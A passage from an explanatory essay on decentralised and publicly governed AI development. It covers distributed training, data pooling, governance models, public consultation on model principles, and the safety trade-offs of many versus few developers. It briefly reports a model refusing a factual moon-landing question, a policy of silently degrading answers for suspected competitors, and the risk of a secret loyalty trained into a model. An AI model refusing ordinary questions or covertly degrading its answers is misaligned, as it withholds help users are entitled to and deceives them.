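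- **Bitcoin** pays the owners of the computers that maintain it, which have cost about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, larger than Grok 4's.

Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so Folding@home's speed would not carry over directly. Bitcoin's owners invest because they expect to make money, and it isn't clear who would pay the contributors to a free model. Even $30 billion is less than a tenth of what the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 alone.

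A few large participants might do better than thousands of small ones. If ten national computing centres each lent 1,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and the chips ran at the speed of the small Olmo run, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than four times as many as Apertus used and about an eighteenth of Grok 4's total. Each centre would have enough memory to train its own copy of a large model, and ten copies is close to the number at which Charles and colleagues found only a small loss of quality. The run would need no new technique, but the centres would have to agree to give up their machines at the same time.

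### Large firms can use the same methods

Google invented DiLoCo and is still developing it for its own training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, addresses the problem that a huge cluster always has some broken chips. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average. With ordinary training, set up to continue on the working chips when others fail, the cluster did useful work only 40% of the time. Splitting the chips into 16 groups that don't wait for one another raised this to 86%.

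Low-communication methods also help firms that can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects firms to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Kryś and colleagues say that OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5, and Google Gemini 1.5, across several data centres, and they expect large firms to quickly adopt any advance from decentralised projects.

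The methods therefore lower the minimum size of a useful data centre but do not close the gap between large and small developers. The number of chips a developer has matters as much as before, and the firms with the most chips can now combine them over longer distances.

### Pooling data without handing it over

So far the participants have contributed computers, but they might also contribute text they are unwilling to give away, such as medical records, private archives or newspapers behind a paywall. In federated learning, the data stay with their owners. For example, ten hospitals could each train a copy of a model on their own records and send only the changed parameters to a coordinator, who averages them. Douillard and colleagues describe DiLoCo as a variant of this method, so the steps are nearly the same, but the purpose is different.

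Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage here, because far more data are private than public. It could produce models that fit local circumstances better, and it could let countries work together without sending data across borders. But federated learning requires every data owner to have enough hardware to train the full model. The updates and the finished model can also reveal something about the data, because models sometimes memorise passages. And owners can't easily withdraw later, because averaging has mixed their contributions with everyone else's.

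FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, is designed to let data owners withdraw from a shared model. It is a mixture of experts, a model made of several sub-networks with a router that picks which of them process each token. A data owner takes a public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert beside it on private data. The owner hands over the expert and keeps the data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the experts work together although nobody trained them jointly. If a newspaper withdraws, the developer removes its expert and the rest of the model still works without retraining. But the newspaper can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and people may still be able to extract some of the training text from an expert.

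### Would the model's values be any different?

Training a model on many parties' computers does not by itself change its training data. Pluralis-8B trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational quality, and Covenant-72B trained mainly on DCLM, another filtered web collection. In both cases the organisers chose the text, and contributors from anywhere in the world would have produced much the same model. English web collections from different teams tend to have similar political leanings, so these two probably didn't add much variety. Covenant AI also did the fine-tuning itself, separately from the network, using public collections of example conversations, so contributors had no part in the stage that sets many of a model's opinions.

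Defences against cheating further restrict what participants can do. A Covenant-72B contributor who trained on Quechua newspapers instead of the assigned web pages would appear to the validator to have skipped the work. Pluralis admitted only machines running its unmodified software. Organisers can't rely on trust when anyone can join, so they have to control exactly what each participant does.

The organisers also keep other kinds of control. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds all of Pluralis-8B's parameters. This is true of the outside contributors, but Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages and ran the service that saved copies of the model, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. Covenant AI complained of similar control at Bittensor, the blockchain network on which it had trained its model. When Covenant left the network in April 2026,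 its founder Sam Dare alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the network and had cut off its payments to Covenant's projects. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Steeves responded without addressing the claims.

DiLoCo does not require the organisers to choose all the text. Douillard and colleagues gave each participant a different cluster of similar web pages, and the final model was about as good as when everyone had a random mix. The clusters came from one web collection, so they differed less than the texts of Japanese and Portuguese libraries would. Still, the result suggests that participants could train on their own texts and get a usable shared model.

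Each party's influence on the model would depend on how the contributions are averaged. In Google's decoupled version, a group that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much. This weighting makes sense when one company owns everything. In a cooperative, it would give the most influence to the participants with the most chips, who would seldom be speakers of low-resource languages. Equal weights would avoid this but might let a participant with little text or poor text make the model worse.

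Pooling data has a better chance of changing a model's values, because it can bring in texts that no web crawler finds. But a FlexOlmo expert trained on Peruvian newspapers would affect an answer only if the router chose it, and later fine-tuning could still hide its influence. Federated learning could also give communities a say in how an assistant behaves, by letting them train it together on their example answers and ratings while keeping those private.

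## Who would own and govern a shared model?

Governing a shared model involves five decisions: what data goes in, what values the developers train the model towards, who gets computing time, who may use or copy the result, and who can withdraw it. Asking who makes these decisions is more useful than asking who owns the model or the computers. Contributors to the internet training runs owned the computers but had no say in what the models learned. Legal ownership of the model doesn't settle much either. Apertus's permissive licence, for example, lets anyone copy and alter the model without asking the Swiss institutions that built it.

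The table gives the likely answers for seven arrangements. The joint laboratory and the large partnership exist only as proposals.

| Arrangement | Data | Values | Computing time | Use and copying | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | The institute, within national law | The institute or its ministry | The national computing centre | Anyone, if the weights are open | Nobody, once others hold copies |
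| Multi-country consortium | The partners | Whichever partners do the post-training | The centres that grant time | Anyone, if the weights are open | Nobody, once others hold copies |
| Joint laboratory of states | A council of members | A council of members | A council of members | Members first | The council, if the weights stay secret |
| Public-private partnership | Governments and firms | Governments and firms | Partners, by contribution | Partners, by rank | The partners, if the weights stay secret |
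| Public service running open models | The original developers | The original developers, plus the operator's instructions | The operator | Anyone the operator admits | The operator can end the service but not the model |
| Token-based network | The organiser of each run | The organiser of each run | Machine owners, in return for tokens | Anyone, if the weights are open | Nobody, once others hold copies |
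| Private firm under public rules | The firm | The firm, within the law | The firm | Customers, on terms a regulator can review | The firm or a regulator |

No project can offer both free copying and a real right of withdrawal. Open weights also make a bad decision about values matter less, because people who dislike the defaults can retrain the model. Governance therefore matters most for projects that would keep their weights secret, and for the many users who will never retrain a model.

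### Institutes, consortia and services

A national institute can act fairly quickly because it answers to one government and one legal system. Spain's ALIA, an open language model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is already running, according to the Estonian e-Governance Academy (eGA). A consortium such as OpenEuroLLM spreads the cost and makes it harder for one government to dictate the result. But its members have to agree on values that a single institute could choose alone, and Prelude came out before anyone had chosen them.

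A public body that only runs existing open models avoids the cost of training. It can choose between models, write the standing instructions they follow, and keep users' conversations away from a foreign company, but it has no control over the training data. Running existing models seems a sensible first step for a country with little money, as long as others keep releasing good ones.

Token-based networks pay people for the use of their machines and may also let them vote. If votes are allocated by token holdings, the largest holders decide, which makes them more like a company's shareholders than a cooperative's members. Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor was about a narrower power, the ability to cut off payments, but a project that depends on those payments has to take into account whoever controls them.

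Tarkowski and Sieker's *European Public AI Policy Brief* defines public AI by its transparent governance, public accountability, equitable access to core components and focus on public purposes. The project that commissioned the brief, reframe[Tech] at the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls for a family of European models that are permanently open and democratically governed. Permanent openness is a clear commitment that a licence can secure, but "democratically governed" could mean anything from a minister's oversight to a citizens' vote on each principle.

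Budgets so far are small. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* reports that the European Commission set a target of €1 billion a year for AI in 2018 and announced the same amount as a new milestone eight years later. Organisations in the EU invest roughly €224 billion a year in putting AI to use, about €64 billion of it public money. The Commission's €1 billion is less than 2% of that public share, and only part of the €1 billion could go to building models.

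### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, exists because accelerators became too expensive for any university and then for small countries. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" apply the same reasoning to computing clusters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts the cost argument but thinks the comparison fails on security. Particle physics has few military uses, so rivals can share a laboratory. A frontier model may be a strategic asset that members would want to steal, and Belfield considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

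Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield bases this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies belong to one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays and determines how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield adds that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

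To compare this partnership with a private project and a purely national one, Belfield ranks the three on seven properties.

| Properties | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Being non-adversarial, peaceful and hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |

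The allied project comes first on five of the seven. If a first place counts as 1, a second as 2 and a third as 3, its places add up to 10, while those of the other two add up to 16 each. The ranks are one scholar's judgments, however, and the allied project comes last on feasibility, without which the other six properties don't matter. Several of the properties also overlap, since a project that rivals find less threatening will count as both non-adversarial and peaceful. (Whether a single large project would make AI safer is a separate argument.)

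Of the seven properties, legitimacy comes closest to pluralism. Belfield uses the term to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits. The proposed members are rich democracies in North America, Europe, East Asia and Australia, so Nigerians, Indians and Brazilians would have no vote. If the project copied the F-35's tiers, smaller members would also get the model later than the country that paid most.

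A shared veto could give small members more power. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would prevent one member from secretly training a model for its own ends, but it could also halt the project. If ten members each independently approved 95% of proposed runs, all ten would approve only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰). Members could limit the veto to security and settle other questions by majority, but they would then sometimes be outvoted on values.

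America's allies could also build a laboratory without the United States. They have the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that every advanced chip depends on, along with researchers in Britain and Canada and cheap electricity in Scandinavia. Belfield cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years on AI research inspired by CERN. That is about €14 billion to €20 billion a year, compared with the €1 billion a year it later announced. He doubts that an allied project without the United States is credible, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on it for their defence.

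#### Who could join

Any international laboratory would need to settle its membership before its members could decide its values. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes two approaches in existing AI diplomacy. The OECD principles and the Council of Europe's convention tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and so appeal to states that already share those commitments. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is open to all states and stresses sovereignty, development and wider access. According to the paper, only this initiative and WAICO, an emerging organisation, combine universal membership with those priorities.

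Each approach to governing a shared model has a drawback. A club of democracies could agree that the model should criticise governments freely, but it would exclude a large part of the world's population. A universal body would include those people's governments, many of which would object to that principle. States could avoid this disagreement by sharing only the computers and the pretraining and leaving post-training to each member. This would help populations whose governments represent them reasonably well.

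### Private firms under public rules

Leaving the models with private firms and regulating them costs the public least. Gahntz recommends four measures that would help in nearly any future AI market: requirements that products work together, rules that make it cheaper to switch cloud suppliers, public purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public money for AI. A government could go further and treat the largest developers as utilities. A regulator would review these companies' prices and require them to serve all customers on equal terms, as many countries do with electricity networks.

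Such rules address overcharging and exclusion well but do little about values, because a company that must sell to everyone on fair terms still chooses the model's training data and which answers to reward. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) identifies a related problem of timing, since laws that treat AI as a product or a platform mostly apply when a system reaches users, after its makers have settled the design. The article recommends dividing authority among many institutions that check one another, but its proposal assumes the courts and civil liberties of a liberal democracy.

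A regulator could instead require companies to publish the principles they train their models to follow and to consult the public about them. Two leading companies have tried consultation voluntarily.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The first experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, which the company calls a constitution. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revised versions. A language model then judges answers against the principles, as in Apertus's charter training, replacing many of the human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that using written principles makes democratic debate easier, because the public can read a list of principles but not the reasons behind thousands of ratings by paid workers.

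In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where they could vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that this kind of training couldn't carry out.

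The selection rule was meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike and found two. A statement's score was the probability that a member of the first group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants. A statement with 98% support in group A and 60% in group B has about 90% support overall but scores only 0.59. Another with 88% support in both groups scores 0.77. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though the first has more support overall.

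The rule protects only groups that the software detects. If a religious minority made up 5% of the participants, all in group A, and they all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.94. Selecting for agreement also removes the questions that divide people, which are the ones that matter most for pluralism.

#### How the public text differed

Huang and colleagues stopped adding statements when the public text had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public text put more weight on objectivity and showing all sides of a question, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

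The team then trained two models that were identical except for the constitution.

| | Public text | Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from people choosing between two models' answers. A lead of 22 points means that people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's text for harmlessness in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. It was also more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's text refused to answer.

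On political opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles matched the public less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on impartiality made it decline more of these questions. People may not want an assistant to answer a survey as they would, so a model that follows the public's principles needn't match its opinions. This is a reason not to use survey matches as the only test of whether a model serves a population.

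The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It provides less evidence about the public's power over the model, because the researchers wrote the 21 opening statements, moderated the rest, set the cut-off for acceptance and reworded the accepted statements as training instructions. They also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution.

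### Consultation since 2024

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a wider consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 sensitive requests. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

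The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50%. The reasoning model had also learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. All participants had to read English. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such consultations.

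*Beyond Preferences* tries to draw principles from the reasons people give as well as their choices. In that 2026 study, 51 people compared two constitutions and said which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI used by the American population. The distinction is useful because someone may want a blunt assistant but think a gentler one suits the public.

Most of these projects fall under what Sherry Arnstein, in her 1969 "ladder" of participation, called tokenism, in which citizens are heard but those in power needn't act on what they say. The Collective Intelligence Project, which still works on public input into frontier models, describes outsiders' leverage as limited. A public developer could go further by committing in its charter to train on whatever text a citizens' body adopts.

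### A Danish proposal for recording disagreement

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose such a body for a national model, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- **Settled** provisions have no serious opposition left after deliberation. Human rights commitments belong here from the start.
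- **Contested** provisions have a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, each with a record of who proposed it and why.
- **Underdetermined** provisions leave a question open until someone knows where and how the model will operate, for example when two countries' laws conflict.

Critics who want a provision marked as contested must show that their disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The same committee must draft both the main and the minority texts, so that the losing side's text isn't badly written. If one group's views appear only as minority texts in version after version, anyone can see that the process may have been captured.

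This handles the problem of national majorities better than Collective Constitutional AI's consensus rule, which left disputed statements out. But a contested provision leaves open what the model should do. The model could present both views, use the main text by default, or refer the question to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to the developers and the organisations that use the model, and it could determine which side's view most users see.

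#### What the simulation tested

No real citizens have tried the procedure, but Beltoft and colleagues simulated it with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, half developers and half citizens drawn by lot. Some citizens were saboteurs who proposed harmful provisions, and honest committee members correctly judged whether a provision was harmful 85% of the time. In nearly all runs, the constitution stayed at least 90% free of harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were saboteurs. When saboteurs instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, that threshold was 80%.

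Much of this protection depends on assuming that every developer is honest. Saboteurs vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time, so if they held all 25 citizen seats, the provision would get about 24 votes from them and 4 from mistaken developers, more than the 25 it needs. Likewise, 25 dishonest developers could defeat 25 honest citizens. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the procedure is safe if a government controls the developers.

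It also assumes every provision has a true label, harmful or harmless. People often disagree about whether a rule on religious satire is harmful, and a committee member can't be "right" about that 85% of the time in the same sense.

The results show why committees are slow. Citizens made 20 proposals per round, and the committee could handle 20 items per round, so every challenge to an existing provision lengthened the queue. After 100 rounds with no saboteurs, 465 items were waiting and 23% of the good proposals had not been adopted. A larger committee, or several working in parallel, would help. It would also help if the committee revised principles once a year while engineers updated the model every few months, although the engineers would then have to interpret principles written without the latest model's abilities in mind.

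### When the state is the author

A government that pays for a model may want the model to praise it. The government could appoint the committee, select the newspapers for pretraining and reject awkward answers during post-training. Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a few thousand articles from a controlled press can shift a model's answers about politics. A sovereign model can therefore be less pluralistic than the foreign one it replaces. People in a country without a free press may be better served by an American company's defaults than by their own ministry's.

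Defenders of public models can point out that full openness makes manipulation easier to detect. Outsiders can search Apertus's training data for propaganda and examine its charter, which they can't do with most commercial models. Governments can also limit their own control over a model, as some do with public broadcasters, by fixing its funding for several years and giving it a board that no single minister appoints. These are good safeguards where courts and journalists can enforce them, but elsewhere a government can publish everything and still punish anyone who complains.

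Majorities can neglect minorities even without propaganda. Latam-GPT's developers postponed work on Indigenous languages because they were short of money, and a committee elected by all of Latin America might well have done the same. Reserved committee seats or a reserved share of the budget would protect these languages more reliably than a general promise to represent everyone.

### Dependence on suppliers

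Public ownership of a model doesn't end reliance on private suppliers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* reports that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, with 83% (about €219 billion) going to American providers. Redirecting 1% of that €219 billion would raise €2.2 billion a year, more than twice the Commission's annual AI target. But governments control only their own purchases, and a local cloud company would still buy its chips from Nvidia.

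Depending on a chip seller is less risky after a purchase than under a rental contract, because a university's own chips keep working if relations with the seller break down, while access to a rented cluster can end with the contract. Public projects can reduce the risk by owning some hardware and writing software that runs on several makers' chips. They also need customers who are ready to use the result. The EU's AI Factories offer companies and public administrations computing and advice in one place, but most governments have not yet tested them. eGA found that the regional administrations it worked with still had fragmented registries and no central data architecture.

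### Consent to the use of data

The people whose writing goes into a model rarely have a say in what developers do with it. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues honoured websites' opt-outs from AI crawling and filtered out personal information. This is stricter than common practice, but they still assumed consent from any website that hadn't opted out. Only a website's owner can opt out, so someone who posted on a forum years ago can't exclude their posts unless the forum's owner excludes the whole site.

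Written permission, which Latam-GPT's makers sought, is better, but it isn't always clear who can give it. An archive may own recordings of an Indigenous community's songs although the singers' descendants object to their use. A project could require agreement from the community's own institutions as well as from the legal owner. Communities don't always agree among themselves, and some would refuse, so the model would be trained on less material about them. A project that promises to represent a culture has to accept such refusals, or it does what its founders criticise large companies for doing.

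Contributors should also be able to withdraw their consent, but ordinary training makes it nearly impossible to remove a text's influence from a finished model. A practical compromise is to leave withdrawn texts out of the next version and to tell contributors from the start that earlier copies will remain in circulation. If a community can't risk losing control of its texts, it is safer to train a separate component on them, such as one of FlexOlmo's experts, provided that nobody publishes that component.

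### A research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, called for an open research commons large enough to work at the frontier. He objects more to the leading laboratories' assumption that the decisions are theirs to make than to particular decisions. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

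The commons would bring together universities, companies and public-interest groups, with public and philanthropic money. It would need frontier-scale computing, access to the best existing models, leading researchers and operational staff. Konwinski accepts that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest laboratories, but hopes that having less money would lead its members to develop new model designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. He compares it to the early internet, where Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build without permission.

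The comparison with protocols supports openness better than it supports the budget. A protocol is a set of rules that anyone can adopt at little cost, while Konwinski himself says a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total. A commons could spend far less by focusing on experiments that others can reuse, and a published training method would be more like a protocol than a finished model is.

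Konwinski names no sum, charter or voting rule, so most of the five decisions remain open. The proposal mainly aims to let top researchers work at the frontier without joining a private company. More people would then understand and criticise frontier models, which is valuable in itself. But researchers from a dozen leading universities could still share a similar outlook, and speakers of Quechua would have no more influence than they have now unless the charter gave them some. The funders could require such a charter before the first training run, when they have the most leverage.

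## Would spreading AI capability make the world safer?

Few people want more countries to have nuclear weapons, even if that would represent the world's population more fairly. If advanced AI can do comparable harm, each additional developer adds danger, and pluralism might not be worth the risk. This challenges the last of the six claims in the case for pluralistic development, that spreading capability does not make the world less safe overall.

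### The case for few developers

Belfield argues that governments can supervise frontier AI by watching only five to ten companies, because a frontier training run needs huge, visible data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain. He says many steps in that supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 worldwide for each export-controlled item in nuclear technology. A regulator could require a risk assessment before each large run, inspect the developer's security, test the model before release and deny chips to any company that refused.

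Such rules must identify risky training runs before anyone can test the model, and they usually use computation as a proxy for risk. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. Apertus, the largest of the public models, used about a sixteenth of that. The safety objection therefore has little force against today's public and cooperative models. It applies to a more ambitious pluralism, in which many parties reach the frontier or the leading firms publish their weights.

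AI development is also easier to pause when there are few developers. Five companies that discover a dangerous flaw might agree on a pause in one meeting, but a group of a hundred would probably include one that refuses. A developer with no close rival can also spend longer on safety tests with less risk of being overtaken.

### A simple model of many holders

If each of *N* holders of a dangerous capability independently has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

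1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The yearly risk is then about 2.5% with five holders and about 39% with a hundred. With five holders, the cumulative risk also reaches about 39% over twenty years, so keeping the number small delays a catastrophe without preventing it, unless *p* falls in the meantime.

The figure for a hundred holders changes a great deal with the assumptions:

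| Assumption about the 100 holders | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, equally capable, no defensive benefit | 39% |
| Checks on one another halve each holder's risk | 22% |
| Five are at the frontier and 95 are a tenth as dangerous | 7% |
| All share exactly the same flaws | 0.5% |

In the last row, all hundred holders fail at once, so monoculture is less safe than it looks. The expected number of catastrophes is still one every two years, the same as with independent holders. Diversity makes at least one failure more likely, but makes it less likely that all the holders fail together. That is a good trade if the world can recover from a single failure, but a terrible one if a single failure is irreversible.

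Unequal capability among developers lowers the risk only temporarily. A model's danger depends on what it can do rather than how it ranks, and a developer who trails by a year will have today's frontier capability next year. Counting developers can also understate how many people have a capability, because everyone who downloads a model's published weights has it too. A hundred developers with closed models could therefore be safer than one developer with an open model.

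More holders can also help with defence by finding one another's flaws or closing security holes. To keep the total risk constant, adding a sixth holder would have to cut the risk from each holder by about a sixth, and going from five holders to a hundred would have to cut it by 95%. A cut of a sixth is plausible if the newcomer is a competent public laboratory that tests the others' models, but a 95% cut isn't. The defensive benefit is therefore a better argument for a few more developers than for unlimited spread.

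### The unilateralist's curse

A deliberate, well-meant action can also cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits, and a single landowner who expected little harm released them.

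Let *V* be the action's true value, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a person's error is below *x*. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts anyway is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose nobody is selfish or biased, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. One person would act wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

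Publishing the weights of a powerful model fits the description well because one developer can do it alone, nobody can reverse it, and well-meaning developers can disagree about whether it helps. In the many-holders model each holder adds a separate risk, but under the curse a single decision to publish determines the outcome for everyone.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. These people could share their evidence, require a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. In the co-authors' simulations, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

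Who should vote is harder to settle. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. This objection applies strongly to AI, because the people who run frontier laboratories mostly believe that someone should build frontier models, and those who find it too dangerous tend to work elsewhere. A vote among the laboratories would therefore lean towards going ahead, even if they all voted honestly. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for including everyone the action would affect, which here means nearly everyone. The curse is therefore a reason to avoid scattered decisions and to include more people in joint ones.

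The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as with a shared veto over training runs, because the most pessimistic member then decides whether the group acts.

The main objection is that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring their peers, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this history as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that earlier societies discouraged independent action too much, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount. The historical record also includes few irreversible technologies, so it is a weak guide to releasing one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So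 Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse isn't a flaw of all collective action and that people who allow for it can avoid it. This is true, but allowing for it requires a developer to doubt its own judgment just when publishing would bring it customers and prestige.

### What a single holder would lose

The simple formula gives the lowest risk when *N* is 1, but it assumes that *p* stays the same when nobody outside can check the holder's work. If losing outside scrutiny raised the holder's yearly risk from 0.5% to 2.5%, a single holder would be about as dangerous as five holders at 0.5% each.

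There are reasons to expect that spreading AI capability would make the world somewhat safer. Outside researchers find problems that a developer overlooks or would rather not publish, and some of their methods require access to a model's weights. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses open-weight models for part of its safety research. Relying on a single supplier would also create a complete monoculture. Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but calls the instinct to centralise access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate.

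Having few developers also doesn't mean that they can keep their models secure. The RAND research institute defines five levels of security for AI developers. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the higher levels are meant to protect against states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached even the third level. Companies may have improved since, but a single successful theft would spread the capability to the thieves without giving the public any of the benefits.

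### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most thorough analysis of these trade-offs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Centralising its development would mean merging the Western projects or closing all but the leader, and either would need heavy US government involvement.

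A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, but Forethought thinks this benefit might be small, because governments could regulate a race between several companies, and competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and examine one another's systems. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead over China and leave time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources or try harder to steal the model, and a government that had centralised development to win the race might find a pause politically impossible.

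The clearest drawback is greater concentration of power. The project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as training a secret loyalty into the model. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Lawmakers could require it to share access, but Forethought notes that the project could abandon such a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

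The effect on security is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but it would attract more serious attacks. It could even have more weak points than several smaller projects if it employed many more people.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising AI development would be good, and that it is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. It adds that the difference between good and bad versions of either centralised or decentralised development is larger than the difference between the two approaches. The conclusion depends partly on the researchers' view that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 50%, and expects a single project to be more careful, could accept most of the analysis and still favour centralising.

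#### Replies

The LessWrong discussion of the essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* contains several good objections. One commenter compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe systems. If attack is easier than defence, one unsafe system does more harm than a safe one can prevent, so the world should build as few systems as possible.

One of the essay's authors answered that a single responsible project could also save the rest, for example by sharing a reliable way to make AI safe. He compared five projects, two of which have made AI safe, with a single project that has a 40% chance of doing so. With five projects, somebody certainly has a safe system but three others have unsafe ones, while with one project there is a 60% chance that nobody has a safe system. The five are better if safe systems can contain unsafe ones, and worse if they can't. He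 thought one good project would help more at current levels of capability, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. This seems to be the central disagreement, and neither side has much evidence about that later stage.

Another argument was that having more projects could make theft more likely, even if attackers had to split their effort. To use invented numbers, attackers with a 50% chance of stealing from a single project might have only a 33% chance of stealing from each of three, but they would then have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.67³). One reply was that security only has to be good enough, and that the American government could probably protect two to five projects against other states.

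Some commenters expected a central project to slow progress, as they think happened in nuclear fusion research, and saw this as a benefit because it would leave more time for safety work. Forethought, by contrast, had listed bureaucracy among the things that might shrink the American lead. One participant later concluded that two projects are probably better than either one or six. That makes sense if the second project provides most of the outside scrutiny and each further one mainly adds risk. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also suggests that several projects would ease much of the concern about power, but warns that three might still be too few and could collude.

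Six Californian companies would check one another's power without making frontier AI much more culturally diverse. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), unfinished research published by Forethought, covers a broader arrangement, an AGI project that several governments would run together.

### How long does a dangerous capability stay with a few?

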